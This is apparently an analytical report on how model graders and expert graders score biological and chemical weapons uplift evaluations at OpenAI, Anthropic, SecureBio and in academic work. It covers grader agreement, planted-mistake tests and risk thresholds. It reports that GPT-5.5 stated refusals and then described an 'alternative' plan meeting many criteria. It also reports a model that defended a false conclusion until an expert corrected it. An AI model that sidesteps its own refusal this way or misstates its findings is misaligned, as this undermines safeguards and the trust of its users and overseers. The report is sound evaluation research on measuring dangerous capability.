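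The numerical errors matter because quantities and conditions often determine whether a synthesis works. If a grader marks a correct value as wrong, a correct answer loses points. If these errors affect all answers equally, they add noise without favouring any group.

Charitable reading is more likely to distort an uplift estimate. When the grader favors one answer, it doesn't penalize some of that answer's gaps, so the difference between the two scores is too large. In a trial with human participants, the favored answers might often be the AI-assisted ones, which tend to be fluent and detailed. More mistakes would then go unpenalized in that group, which is a differential grading error. The chemists' comments don't show how often this happened. A second-hand summary from the company that ran the trial is weak evidence, though the chemists had read the grader's reasons closely and had no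 obvious motive to invent a fault.

### Planted mistakes

A separate test measured how often each grader caught a known mistake. GPT-4.1 inserted realistic technical mistakes into answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at subtlety levels from 1 to 6 on a 10-point scale. Kaunismaa and colleagues left out the higher levels because those changes were arguably not mistakes. The grader then compared each altered answer with another Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer, and a language model judged whether the grader had noticed each mistake and lowered the score for it.

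The anchored comparison caught 50.9% of the mistakes. The keyword rubric caught 10.5%, because most mistakes leave enough keywords in place. Even at the lowest level of subtlety, where the mistakes were close to absurd, the anchored comparison caught only 72.6%.

These results are for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Kaunismaa and colleagues tried three other models in its place, and the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, caught 34.3% of the mistakes. Llama 4 Maverick did no better, although it had been the most consistent of the four when repeating the same comparison. A grader can give the same verdict every time and still miss most of the mistakes, so developers can't substitute repeatability for a test like this one.

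A grader could miss half of the mistakes and still agree with chemists 88% of the time when comparing pairs of answers, so high agreement on pairs doesn't show that a grader reliably detects the errors that matter most. Suppose one answer contains six mistakes and another contains three. A grader that detects each mistake half the time, picks the answer in which it detected fewer, and picks at random when the numbers are equal will choose the better answer 83% of the time. If the answers differ only in one critical error, the same grader will choose correctly 75% of the time, because it detects the error in half of the cases and picks correctly by chance in half of the rest. A third of its correct choices are therefore due to chance. When it scores the flawed answer alone, it misses the error half the time.

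The revision may have made planted mistakes harder to detect. A comparison now covers three or four subgoals with four points for each, or about 12 to 16 points in total, down from 30 to 40. An altered answer contained several planted mistakes, and the shorter comparison has less room to mention each one. Agreement with the chemists stayed the same after the revision, but Kaunismaa and colleagues don't report how many planted mistakes the longer version would have caught.

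One model inserted the mistakes, another graded the answers, and a model judged whether the grader had caught them. Kaunismaa and colleagues report no check by chemists of whether the planted mistakes were real or the final judgments were right. The true detection rate is higher than 50.9% if some of the changes were harmless, and lower if the judging model gave credit for vague criticism. The chemists didn't look for planted mistakes themselves, so there is no human rate to compare it with. The paper also doesn't report how often the grader raised false alarms, which matters because a grader that objected to nearly everything would catch many planted mistakes.

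Tests in other fields give very different detection rates. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), a majority vote of model graders detected 87% of the faults planted in records of AI agents doing clinical work. Adding a rule-based checker raised this to 97%. The benchmark's original grader caught 91% of those faults but accepted all 38 runs in which the agent skipped a laboratory check. *ProReviewer* (2026) tested automated reviewers on 115 research papers with one planted error each, and the best system reported 27% of the errors. It often overlooked inconsistent numbers, and it sometimes noted an error in its working log but left it out of the review.

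The material the graders read probably explains much of this range. A record of actions, like the logs in RAND's DNA-ordering test, shows what an agent did, while a research paper or synthesis protocol requires the grader to work out what would follow from a wrong value. The 50.9% figure therefore applies to one grader on one kind of text, and another uplift study would need to plant its own mistakes to test its grader.

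### Published procedures as a test of the rubric

Kaunismaa and colleagues also graded procedures that were almost certainly correct. They took articles from a journal of organic synthesis that publishes detailed, expert-vetted procedures for harmless compounds. For each article, a model wrote a question that the article would answer. The researchers then built rubrics and anchors from model answers, as they had for the weapons tasks, and graded the article as if a model had written it.

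| | Llama 3.3 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Published procedures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of keywords found | 39.6% | 82.1% | 40.4% |
| Anchored comparison (0–8) | 0.8 | 2.6 | 4.6 |

On the keyword rubric, the published procedures scored about the same as the weaker model's answers and less than half as high as Claude's. Kaunismaa and colleagues attributed this to inaccuracies in the model answers behind the rubrics. Claude's score is also partly circular, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written some of the anchors from which the researchers took the keywords. Its new answers therefore earned points partly for resembling its earlier ones.

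This could seriously distort a trial with human participants. A participant with only a search engine might copy a sound published procedure, while one with a model would hand in something close to the model's usual answer. On these figures, the keyword rubric could score the second participant twice as high as the first, and the study would report a large uplift where there was none. Kaunismaa and colleagues warn that the test probably exaggerates the rubric's faults, because models do much worse on research-level synthesis than on the weapons tasks. When the model answers are mostly right, a correct human answer should share more of their keywords.

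The anchored comparison ranked the three sources correctly, but the published procedures scored only 0.6 above parity with apparently inaccurate anchors, on a scale that allowed up to 4. The grader may have missed many of the anchors' mistakes, as the planted-mistake test suggests. It may also have marked the published procedures down for omitting details that a trained chemist wouldn't need.

### One retrained model, two headline figures

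The choice of grader had a large effect on the paper's main result. Kaunismaa and colleagues express the gain from retraining as the share of the gap between a weak model and a strong one that the retrained model closes:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{m(F) - m(W)}{m(S) - m(W)}$$

Here $m$ is the average score from a given grader, $W$ is the weak model, $F$ is the same model after retraining, and $S$ is the strong model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For Llama 3.3 70B, the retrained model closed 38.8% of the gap when graded by anchored comparison and 61.5% when graded by keyword rubric. Both figures measure how much the model's answers improved. Nobody carried out a task with the retrained model, so neither figure shows how much it would help a novice.

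Some grading errors cancel out in this formula. If a grader scores every answer two points too high, both subtractions remove the extra points, and if it inflates every difference by half, the division removes the inflation. Uniform errors like these matter a great deal when a score is compared with a fixed threshold. Jin and colleagues found that the model grader scored harmful answers 18.4 points higher than the experts did on a 100-point scale. They use it only to rank models, not to measure absolute risk.

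Uniform leniency therefore can't explain the difference between 38.8% and 61.5%. The retrained model's answers must have scored higher, relative to those of the other two models, under the rubric than in the anchored comparison. This is probably because retraining improved the model's technical vocabulary more than its accuracy. The choice of tasks might also explain part of the difference. Kaunismaa and colleagues drop any task on which the strong model's lead is four standard errors or less. The lead depends on the grader, so the two averages might not cover the same tasks.

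The graders also differed on which models gained least. Llama 3.1 8B had the smallest gain of the four open-weight models under anchored comparison, at 24.7%. Kaunismaa and colleagues single out the larger Gemma 2 27B as the low result under the keyword rubric, at 34.2%. A developer deciding which model needed the most attention could thus reach a different answer depending on the grader.

Answer length could have distorted both figures even more. Longer answers tended to score higher with either grader. On the task where length affected Llama's anchored score most, an extra 1,000 characters added 0.14 points, which Kaunismaa and colleagues equate with closing about 11% of the gap. Llama's answers to that task averaged roughly 4,000 characters and Claude's 8,000. If retraining had only made Llama write as much as Claude, it might have appeared to close 44% of the gap, more than the 38.8%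 in the main result. To prevent this, the researchers aimed for answers of about 6,200 characters and discarded any more than 1,000 characters longer or shorter.

If 0.14 points is 11% of the gap, the whole gap on that task is only about 1.3 points on the 0–8 scale. A critical error confined to one of four subgoals can lower a score by up to one point, so missing it could raise an answer's score by most of the gap between the weak and strong models. Over many answers, random misses affect all three averages in similar ways. Missed errors would inflate the gain if the grader missed more of them in the retrained model's answers than in the others.

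The 38.8% figure is the better supported of the two, because the anchored comparison agreed more with the chemists and caught more planted mistakes. There is no estimate of the gain based on the chemists' preferences, but the trial collected some of the data for one. The chemists compared the retrained model with the original Llama in 18 pairs, and Claude with the original Llama in 25. Dividing their average preference for the retrained model by their average preference for Claude would give a rough expert version of the same percentage. It would be imprecise, with so few pairs and only four of the eight tasks, but it might still show whether the chemists' preferences imply a figure nearer to 39% or to 62%.

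## OpenAI: from an expert-scored trial to model-graded questions

Kaunismaa and colleagues published enough about their graders for a reader to compare them with the chemists. OpenAI has used both experts and models to grade biological answers since January 2024, but its report on that year's trial and four system cards from 2025 (documents describing the safety tests of new models) give no figure for how often the two agreed. Over the same period, OpenAI went from having experts score people's answers to having a model score other models' answers, and later to using short questions that take less judgment to grade.

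### The trial of January 2024

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with 50 biologists who had doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the other half to use both the internet and GPT-4. The students used the ordinary GPT-4, while the biologists used a research version that didn't refuse dangerous questions. OpenAI divides the creation of a biological threat into five stages (ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release), and each participant did one written task for each stage.

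Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity firm, wrote the tasks and rubrics. One of its experts, who had a doctorate in virology and over ten years' experience assessing biological threats, scored every answer from 1 to 10 on three scales. Accuracy measured whether the answer included the key steps, completeness measured whether it had the practical detail needed to carry them out, and innovation measured whether it took a new approach. The graders didn't know which participants had used GPT-4. A second outside expert confirmed the scores, and OpenAI then "triple-checked" them with a model grader.

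OpenAI tried model grading alongside the experts, but it doesn't say which model it used, how often the model's scores differed from theirs, or whether a difference ever led to a changed score. The second expert's role is almost as hard to interpret, because that expert confirmed a colleague's score instead of scoring the answer independently. With 100 participants, five tasks and three scales, the trial produced about 1,500 scores, which would have allowed a much larger comparison than RAND's 48 answers.

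The accuracy rubric handled critical errors better than a list of points that are added up. A participant who missed a preliminary step got no points for the more advanced steps after it, since the early failure would have prevented them from succeeding. Under this rule, a grader who wrongly credits an early step also allows the participant to earn the later points, so two graders could agree on nearly every item and still give scores several points apart. OpenAI doesn't say whether the rubrics it later gave to a model grader kept this rule.

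Access to GPT-4 raised the biologists' average accuracy by 0.88 points and their completeness by 0.82. For students the gains were 0.25 and 0.41. None of these differences was statistically significant after OpenAI adjusted for the number of tests it ran. It tested each measure, task and group separately, and five measures, five tasks and two groups make 50 tests. The adjustment would then require a p-value below 0.001 in each test, with about 25 people in each arm. OpenAI adds in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested nothing else and made no adjustment. The trial is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4 made no difference.

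It is also unclear what the completeness scores measured. OpenAI noticed that participants with GPT-4 tended to write longer answers with more relevant detail, and suggested that they may have recorded more without having found more. Someone using a search engine can find a detail and not copy it down, whereas a model's text includes it by default. If this happened, the experts graded the text correctly, but their scores didn't accurately reflect what the participants had learned. Blinding wouldn't fix this, and a model grader that agreed perfectly with the experts would have reproduced the problem.

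The trial produced one comparison of two automated methods, but for detecting refusals rather than grading answers. A search for set phrases found refusals in 30 of the students' conversations and 3 of the biologists'. GPT-4 found 28 cases of refusal or technical error among the students and 17 among the biologists. The two counts for the biologists differ almost sixfold, and OpenAI reports no human check of either method. How OpenAI counted refusals later had a large effect on its reported scores.

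### The same grader through four system cards

OpenAI found trials with human participants expensive. For its system cards, it instead asked the models long-form questions about the same five stages, and again wrote the questions and rubrics with Gryphon Scientific. OpenAI's *o3-mini system card* (2025) has results for both o3-mini and o1, a reasoning model from December 2024. It names the grader as a version of o1-preview without the usual safety measures. OpenAI describes "validating agreement with a trusted biosecurity expert" and says it adjusted the rubric and the grader after the expert's feedback. The card gives no agreement figure and doesn't say how many answers the expert read.

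The same statement appears in OpenAI's system cards for *deep research* (February 2025), *o3 and o4-mini* (April) and *ChatGPT Agent* (July), still without a figure. Since the wording didn't change, the cards probably all refer to one validation, done before the end of January 2025. By July, o1-preview was grading answers from a model that could browse the web and work through a task in many steps. If the expert checked only answers from 2024 models, the agreement may not hold for newer ones. RAND's test on Mistral-7B's answers has the same weakness.

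The o3-mini card also reports thousands of comparisons in which 46 biologists judged a model's answer to a long-form question against one written by a human expert. OpenAI drew the human answers from the three best that experts with internet access had given in an earlier evaluation, and reformatted them so that their style wouldn't reveal who wrote them.

| | Model-graded questions | Expert comparisons |
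|---|---|---|
| Grader | o1-preview | 46 biologists with doctorates |
| Decision | Does the answer pass the rubric? | Which of two answers is better? |
| Result for o3-mini without safety measures | Over 20% passed, or twice GPT-4o's pass rate, in four of the five stages | Better than the human answers on accuracy, clarity and ease of execution |

Both results suggest a capable model, but they are hard to combine. An answer can beat a human expert's and still fail the rubric. If o3-mini's pass rate was near 20%, then either most of the best human answers would also have failed, or the rubric rewarded things that the 46 biologists didn't care about. OpenAI could have settled this by having o1-preview score both answers in each pair and reporting how often the biologists preferred the higher-scoring one, as Kaunismaa and colleagues did with 120 pairs. The lists of biological tests in the deep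 research card a month later and in the two cards after that omit the expert comparisons.

### What a validation without a figure can support

According to OpenAI's statement, the expert's feedback led to changes, so the first version of the grader or rubric must have had faults that the expert noticed. OpenAI mentions only one expert, so readers can't tell how much a second would have differed. If OpenAI checked the final grader on the same answers that had prompted the changes, the agreement it saw was probably higher than it would have been on new answers. Outsiders also can't easily repeat the check. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which compares developers' reports with McCaslin and colleagues' standard, lists examples of test material among the items that were less well developed in all the reports.

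The lack of a figure matters more because the pass rates in question were low. Suppose a grader passes every good answer but also wrongly passes a share $f$ of the bad ones. If $p$ is the true pass rate, the reported rate is

$$r = p + (1-p)f$$

If the true pass rate is 10%, a grader that wrongly passes one in nine bad answers produces a measured rate of 20%. The same kind of mistake makes the improvement between models look smaller, so a developer checking for a doubling could miss one. If the older model's true pass rate is 4% and the newer model's is 12%, a grader that passes a tenth of bad answers produces measured rates of about 14% and 21%. The newer model then wrongly clears the 20% mark, while its threefold improvement looks like one of about 1.5 times.

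A small validation couldn't rule out errors of this size. If the expert had failed 20 answers and o1-preview had failed all of them too, its true rate of wrong passes could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. It would take about 100 such answers, with no mistakes, to lower that limit to 3%.

Comparisons between models scored by the same grader are more reliable than the pass rates, provided the grader's errors don't change with the style of the answers. OpenAI also hasn't based its decisions entirely on these scores. As a precaution, it treated ChatGPT Agent as having High biological capability, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat, though it said it didn't have definitive evidence.

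For that launch, OpenAI also invited seven experts to spend three to five hours each with a version of the agent that didn't refuse. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10, but reported that it gave incorrect details that could set back a user with some experience by months and cost thousands of dollars. In the model-graded test, the agent passed more than 20% of the time at every stage. The experts weren't marking the same answers, so it is unclear whether o1-preview would have penalized the details that worried them. Their ratings also can't replace blind grading, because each expert chose what to try and knew a model had written the answers.

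### GPT-6 Astra: short answers and refusals

By September 2026, OpenAI no longer included the long-form questions in its list of tests. It had described them since January 2025 as close to saturation, meaning they no longer told strong models apart. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5* card, from mid-2026, already combined closed-ended questions about biorisk knowledge with two sets of open-ended troubleshooting questions. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses four tests to judge whether the model reaches the High level, two of them multiple-choice and two with short written answers.

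| Test | Format | Score | Score with refusals counted as correct | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 multiple-choice | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 multiple-choice | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 108 short-answer | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 short-answer | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

In its description of the two short-answer tests, OpenAI doesn't say who or what grades them and mentions no validation. Grading them should be easier than grading a protocol, because the grader can compare the model's answer with one the question writer already has. In both tests, the writer put a known error into a procedure and described the failed result, and the model has to find the cause or the remedy. In Lin's school examinations, model graders with only the official answer agreed with one another about as well as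 those with a full rubric. The main risk is that a grader marks down a different remedy that would also work.

Only large grading errors would change either result. Even with refusals counted as correct, Astra would reach the ProtocolQA threshold only if the grader had wrongly failed at least ten answers, about one in six of those it failed. On TroubleshootingBench, with refusals counted as wrong, Astra's true score would be below the threshold only if the grader had wrongly passed about 19 answers, a quarter of those it passed. Errors that large are possible but would be surprising on questions with a known answer. These figures assume the thresholds are correct, but the thresholds come from human experts' scores, and OpenAI doesn't say whether the same grader marked the experts' answers.

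Refusals had more effect on the tacit-knowledge test, which needs no judgment about whether an answer is correct. Astra answered 63.3% of the questions correctly, well below the threshold. OpenAI then counted every refusal or evasive answer as a success, to get an upper limit on what the model might be able to do. This raised the score to 90%, equivalent to 16 more correct answers out of 60. OpenAI detects refusals with what it calls probes. If the probes had detected fewer than ten, Astra would have passed two of the four thresholds instead of three. The two detection methods in the 2024 trial differed by more than that on the biologists' conversations.

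Results from different cards can also be misleading to compare because the scoring rules differ. In the earlier cards, the model had to pick a single answer to each of 350 virology questions from the same supplier, and the best version of deep research scored 62%. Astra scored 55.8% on a harder test, in which it had to select every correct statement and no incorrect ones. OpenAI also changed its description of the 54% ProtocolQA threshold, from the consensus score of 19 biologists in its earlier cards to the score of a biologist at the 80th percentile in the Astra card.

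These scores are probably more reliable than the long-form ones because they depend less on the grader's judgment. They also measure uplift less directly, because none of the four tests requires a complete plan or involves a person using the model. OpenAI says that further laboratory studies with human participants could change its conclusion.

### SecureBio's assessments

SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tests OpenAI's models before release. According to its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance from the model, but SecureBio kept control of its methods. The tests include four sets of knowledge questions, one of which, World-Class Bio, requires open-ended answers.

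World-Class Bio has 96 questions on knowledge that only a few specialists have. According to SecureBio's (2026) assessment of GPT-5.5, the rubric lists things an answer must contain and things it must not. The second list improves on the RAND and keyword rubrics because an answer can lose credit for a listed mistake even if it includes everything required. SecureBio doesn't say whether experts or a model apply the rubric.

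In ABLE, a test in which an AI agent designs a protein in nine steps, a model grades the planning step by checking whether the plan includes the necessary stages and useful technical details. The other eight steps mostly have reference answers or use software to check the output. GPT-5.5 stated a refusal in every run of the planning step but often went on to describe an "alternative" that met many of the criteria. SecureBio gives such an answer partial credit when it scores the text as written, and excludes the answer when it corrects for refusals. Under OpenAI's rule for its own tests, the answer would count as a full success. GPT-5.6 Sol also refused the planning work, so this model-graded task has produced little usable evidence about either model.

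SecureBio's results can't be used to check OpenAI's model graders, because the only test for which both published an Astra score is the virology test, which is multiple-choice and doesn't depend on a grader's judgment. SecureBio's score, as quoted in the Astra card, is 57.8% with refused questions left out. OpenAI's two figures imply that Astra refused about 7% of the questions. If OpenAI had left those out too, its score would have been about 60%. The remaining gap of roughly two points probably reflects differences in the version tested or in the test settings.

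On World-Class Bio, SecureBio found that Astra scored 61.6%, six points below GPT-5.6 Sol, although Astra had the highest score SecureBio had seen on the virology test. OpenAI has no open-answer result on the same questions to compare. The fall may not be real, because SecureBio's results for GPT-5.5 differ by about as much. In April 2026 it gave a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 a score of 53.2%, but its later report puts GPT-5.6 Sol at 68%, about nine points ahead of GPT-5.5, which implies a score of around 59% for GPT-5.5. The difference could come from changes to the model before release, the treatment of refusals or the grading. SecureBio's margin of 0.6 points for the April score probably covers only the variation between repeated runs, so it would not include a mistake that the grader makes every time.

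SecureBio's staff also question the models directly. They gave ChatGPT Agent ten World-Class Bio questions by hand and counted four correct answers, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3 over ten runs. With so few questions, one misjudged answer would have changed the agent's score by ten percentage points. Three of SecureBio's experts later spent about 22 hours talking with GPT-5.5. They found its scientific reasoning strong, but it once misread a paper and kept defending the false conclusion until an expert pointed out the error.

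Expert review has also changed how SecureBio interprets high scores. A version of Astra without refusals gave the first answer SecureBio had seen earn full credit on both scoring criteria in a task about evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. SecureBio's experts found possible problems with the answer's efficiency and reliability, and were unsure whether it would work in practice.

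## Anthropic: expert-graded planning trials and automated tests

Anthropic kept recruiting people to write plans for experts to grade, while OpenAI moved from trials with people to short questions. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025) covered seven developers and listed such a trial only for Anthropic. OpenAI's January 2024 trial was apparently too old to count. Anthropic's system cards also report automated biology tests of the same models.

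### The acquisition-planning trial

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) describes a trial that contributed directly to a decision about safeguards. Outside participants, in groups of 8 to 10, had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Staff at Deloitte, a consulting firm, graded the plans using a detailed rubric of the key steps. The uplift ratio is an assisted group's average score divided by the control group's.

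| Group | Average score | Uplift ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | – |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70× |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53× |

Anthropic had decided beforehand that a ratio of 2.8 or less would indicate acceptable risk and that a ratio of 5 or more would indicate significant additional risk. Opus 4's ratio was below 2.8, but too close to it for Anthropic to rule out that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training. As a precaution, Anthropic released Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of protections in its safety policy, and kept Sonnet 4 at Level 2. Anthropic also had evidence from Deloitte, whose biosecurity staff had questioned both models over three days and saw substantially more risk from Opus 4 in parts of the process. The Sonnet 4 group used an early version of that model that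 was probably less capable, so its ratio of 1.70 may be too low.

No result in this trial could have reached the upper line of 5, because the control group scored 25% and a perfect score in the assisted group would have given a ratio of 4. Anthropic took both lines from an analysis of real-world uplift, where an unaided novice's chance of success could be much lower than 25%. The card also gives a "raw uplift" of 0.8 as an alternative to the ratio of 5. This probably means an average score of 80% (a ratio of 3.2 here), which Anthropic had used as a threshold in an earlier trial. The lower line of 2.8 corresponds to a score of 70%, seven points above the Opus 4 group.

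Seven points is a small margin for groups this size. Anthropic doesn't say what the ± figures mean. If they are standard deviations and each group had nine people, the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4's ratio runs from roughly 1.8 to 3.6. If they are 95% confidence intervals for the averages, it runs from about 1.4 to 4.4. Both ranges include 2.8, and neither accounts for a bias shared by all the graders.

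### How a new rubric changed an old result

Anthropic had run the same kind of trial for an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the model's system card (February 2025) reports results for two groups of participants. Outside recruits averaged 24% without the model and 50% with it, and Anthropic employees averaged 27% and 57%. Both groups scored about 2.1 times as high with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so Anthropic kept the model at Level 2.

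Deloitte then updated its rubric. Anthropic reported three months later that the ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 1.53 under the new version. Deloitte had apparently regraded the earlier plans, though the card doesn't say whether it regraded those of both sets of participants. The ratio fell by more than a quarter, or nearly 0.6, which is about twice the gap between Opus 4's result and the 2.8 line. If the old rubric would have raised Opus 4's ratio by the same factor, it would have been about 3.5, above the line.

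The reported uplift may have dropped because the first rubric gave AI-assisted plans credit for material that looked right but wasn't. The trial with chemists showed that a keyword rubric can do this. The new rubric may also have given the control group more credit for partial answers. The average scores under the new rubric would help distinguish between these explanations, but Anthropic gives only the ratio. Experts graded the plans both times, so the reported uplift can change considerably even when the kind of grader stays the same.

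### Good scores and critical failures

One of Anthropic's employees scored 91% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but Anthropic found that this plan, the highest-scoring one, contained mistakes that would have made it fail in the real world. Nobody in either group produced a convincing plan without critical failures, and every participant in the Opus 4 trial also had at least one critical failure. Graders who recorded only a total score would have missed that the 91% plan would not work.

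*Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that participants with Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, wrote plans with substantially fewer critical failures (Anthropic's term for critical errors) than the control group did. The scores and the critical failure counts showed an effect in the same direction, but they gave different indications of how close anyone had come to success.

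By the time of Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), Anthropic had changed both the task and the participants. Experts with doctoral-level training now wrote a step-by-step laboratory protocol for a difficult virology task. Deloitte designed the trial and its rubric, but Anthropic doesn't state in the system card who graded the protocols. Graders scored each protocol and counted its critical failures, up to a maximum of 18. Anthropic registered in advance that either a ratio above 2 or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures in the assisted group would signal increased capability.

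The table combines the results in that card with those that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

| Model used by the assisted group | Average score | Critical failures (of 18) | Uplift ratio | Days allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.40 | 9.6 | 1.32× | – |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.50 | 8.4 | 1.82× | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, as first reported | 0.67 | 5.8 | 1.97× | 4 |
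| Claude Opus 4.5, as reported later | 0.61 | 5.6 | – | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.52 | 6.6 | – | 3 |

Opus 4.6 was barely more useful than Opus 4 by average score, but clearly better by critical failures, with about a fifth fewer. A rubric that adds up points can hide this kind of improvement, for example when participants avoid more fatal mistakes but leave out details that also earn points. The extra day may explain part of the change, and Anthropic mentions the different time limits as a possible cause of differences between trials.

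For Opus 4.5, the second card reports a lower average score than the first, which makes the model look less useful, but also fewer critical failures, which makes it look more useful. Anthropic doesn't explain the revision. Deloitte or another grader may have marked the protocols again, or Anthropic may have changed which participants it counted.

The revision matters because the first result was close to a threshold. A ratio of 1.97 and an average of 0.668 imply a control score of about 0.339. If the control group had scored half a percentage point lower, the ratio would have reached 2. With the later figure of 0.61 and the same control score, it would have been only 1.8. The time participants were given also had a large effect. The Opus 4.5 group scored a third higher than the Opus 4 group, but its control group also had four days instead of two and outscored the earlier control group, so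 the ratio rose by only 8%.

### A stricter count

For Opus 4.6, Anthropic lowered the critical-failure threshold from 4.5 to 1.8 and no longer mentioned the ratio of 2. It said the new figure better represents the obstacles people meet when they try to turn a complex protocol into laboratory work. A model now has to do better before it causes concern. The change would not have affected the result for Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, since participants with those models averaged more than five failures, which is above both thresholds.

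There is a reasonable case for the lower figure, because Anthropic had already said that a single critical failure would probably make a protocol unusable. The important measure is therefore the number of protocols with no critical failures. If the 18 possible failures were independent and equally likely, about one protocol in 180 would have none at an average of 4.5 failures, and about one in seven at an average of 1.8. A few skilled participants might avoid most of the failures, which would make protocols without any more common than these estimates. Reporting the number of protocols without critical failures would remove the need to estimate it from an average.

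The change in threshold could have mattered for the next major model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's card for that model (2026) reports improved performance in the protocol trial. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of the card, participants using the model averaged 4.3 critical failures, which would have crossed the old threshold but is far from the new one.

A count like this depends heavily on whether the grader finds the failures. In Kaunismaa and colleagues' test with planted chemistry mistakes, the best model grader caught about half of them. A grader that caught half of the failures in the virology protocols would have counted about 4.2 for Opus 4 and 3.3 for Opus 4.6, and both models would have crossed the old threshold. Missed failures make a model look more dangerous here, because fewer recorded failures mean more capability. They also make a real improvement look smaller,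 as wrong passes would in OpenAI's tests.

### Trials for harder questions

In a second trial in the Opus 4.6 card, 20 people with doctorates in molecular biology had up to 20 hours over three days to write reports on novel biological methods, with or without the model. Anthropic says that multiple expert graders, including former government personnel, assessed the reports independently. It gives more information about these graders than about those in the protocol trial, but does not report an agreement rate.

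Participants with the model scored about twice as high as those without it, but the experts did not broadly judge any single plan to be highly creative or likely to succeed. A low average can double without anyone doing well. Anthropic had decided in advance to treat the result as a sign of concern only if at least some participants fully succeeded. The word "broadly" suggests that some graders may have rated a plan more highly than others did. A table of each grader's verdicts would show how often they disagreed.

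For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked people with doctorates in biology to construct scenarios for catastrophic biological events, then assessed the scenarios for feasibility. It also tested the model working alone with software tools. Every plan from the participants and the model had critical shortcomings, whereas experts consistently constructed largely feasible plans. The experts' results suggest that the graders could recognise a workable plan and weren't simply too strict to accept any. This evidence would be stronger if the graders didn't know which plans the experts had written, but it is unclear from Anthropic's description whether they knew.

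By September 2026, Anthropic's published account dealt mostly with automated tests. The chemical and biological risk section of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has about two pages on evaluations run by people and eleven on automated ones. Anthropic concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model could help a person with basic technical training make a known weapon but couldn't replace the rare expertise needed to develop a new one.

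### The automated tests in the same cards

In the long-form virology tests, a model works alone through two sets of connected tasks that combine workflow design with laboratory protocols. SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science, a scientific consulting firm, helped Anthropic develop the tests. A score below 50% would help rule out the need for Level 3 protections, and a score above 80% would suggest that they are needed. The table lists each model's best score in five attempts.

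| Model | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.5 outscored Sonnet 4.5 on both tests, but Opus 4.5 scored lower on the first. All three Opus models scored close to or above 80% on that test, while participants using them averaged between six and eight critical failures in the protocol trial. The tests and the trial differ in nearly everything, not only in their graders, so this contrast isn't a disagreement between graders. The tests measure a model's best attempt at one set of tasks, while the trial measures people's average performance on another.

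Taking the best of five attempts also makes the result more dependent on grading errors. If every attempt deserves 0.70, but the grader's scores vary around that value with a standard deviation of 0.10, the highest of five scores will average about 0.82, which is above the upper threshold. Anthropic made a related argument about a different automated test, on creative biology. Opus 4 averaged 0.45 on that test, but reached 0.81 when Anthropic took the best of 30 attempts at each question. Anthropic preferred the average because an attacker couldn't tell which answer was correct. The same reasoning seems to apply to at least the laboratory protocols in the virology tests.

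Anthropic does not say what grades the long-form answers, or give an agreement rate with experts, in any of the cards from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6. The scoring rule evidently affected the score, since Anthropic reported 69.7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet under its "most conservative approach". In the Opus 4 card, Anthropic attributes most of the gains over the previous model to sequence design, not to the laboratory protocols. Software can probably check much of a sequence design against known requirements, while grading a laboratory protocol usually takes more judgment. If so, most of the improvement was in the part that is easier to grade reliably.

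People supervised another set of automated tests more closely. Anthropic developed these six computational biology tasks with Faculty, an AI company, and an automatic scorer gave partial credit on a continuous scale. According to the Opus 4.6 card, people from both companies read many of the transcripts by hand. The card also reports the first time a model passed the lower threshold on all six tasks. Anthropic dropped the tasks from its next major biology assessment, for Mythos Preview, because of new concerns about their specifications and "scorer implementations", and said they had played only a very limited role in earlier decisions. Reading the transcripts had apparently not revealed every scoring problem earlier.

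### Anthropic's doubts about human grading

Deloitte staff wrote 33 questions about biological weapons, and external experts graded the models' answers by hand with a separate rubric for each question. The threshold was matching or beating human experts on more than 80% of the questions. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 each beat them on 17 of the 33, but Anthropic considered the test to have "low scoring reliability due to human grading".

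Claude 3.7 Sonnet's result shows some of this variability. Anthropic first reported that the model beat the experts on 17 questions, but the Opus 4 card gives the number as 18. Both scores are below the threshold of 27. The Opus 4.5 card lists the test without a result, and the Opus 4.6 card omits it.

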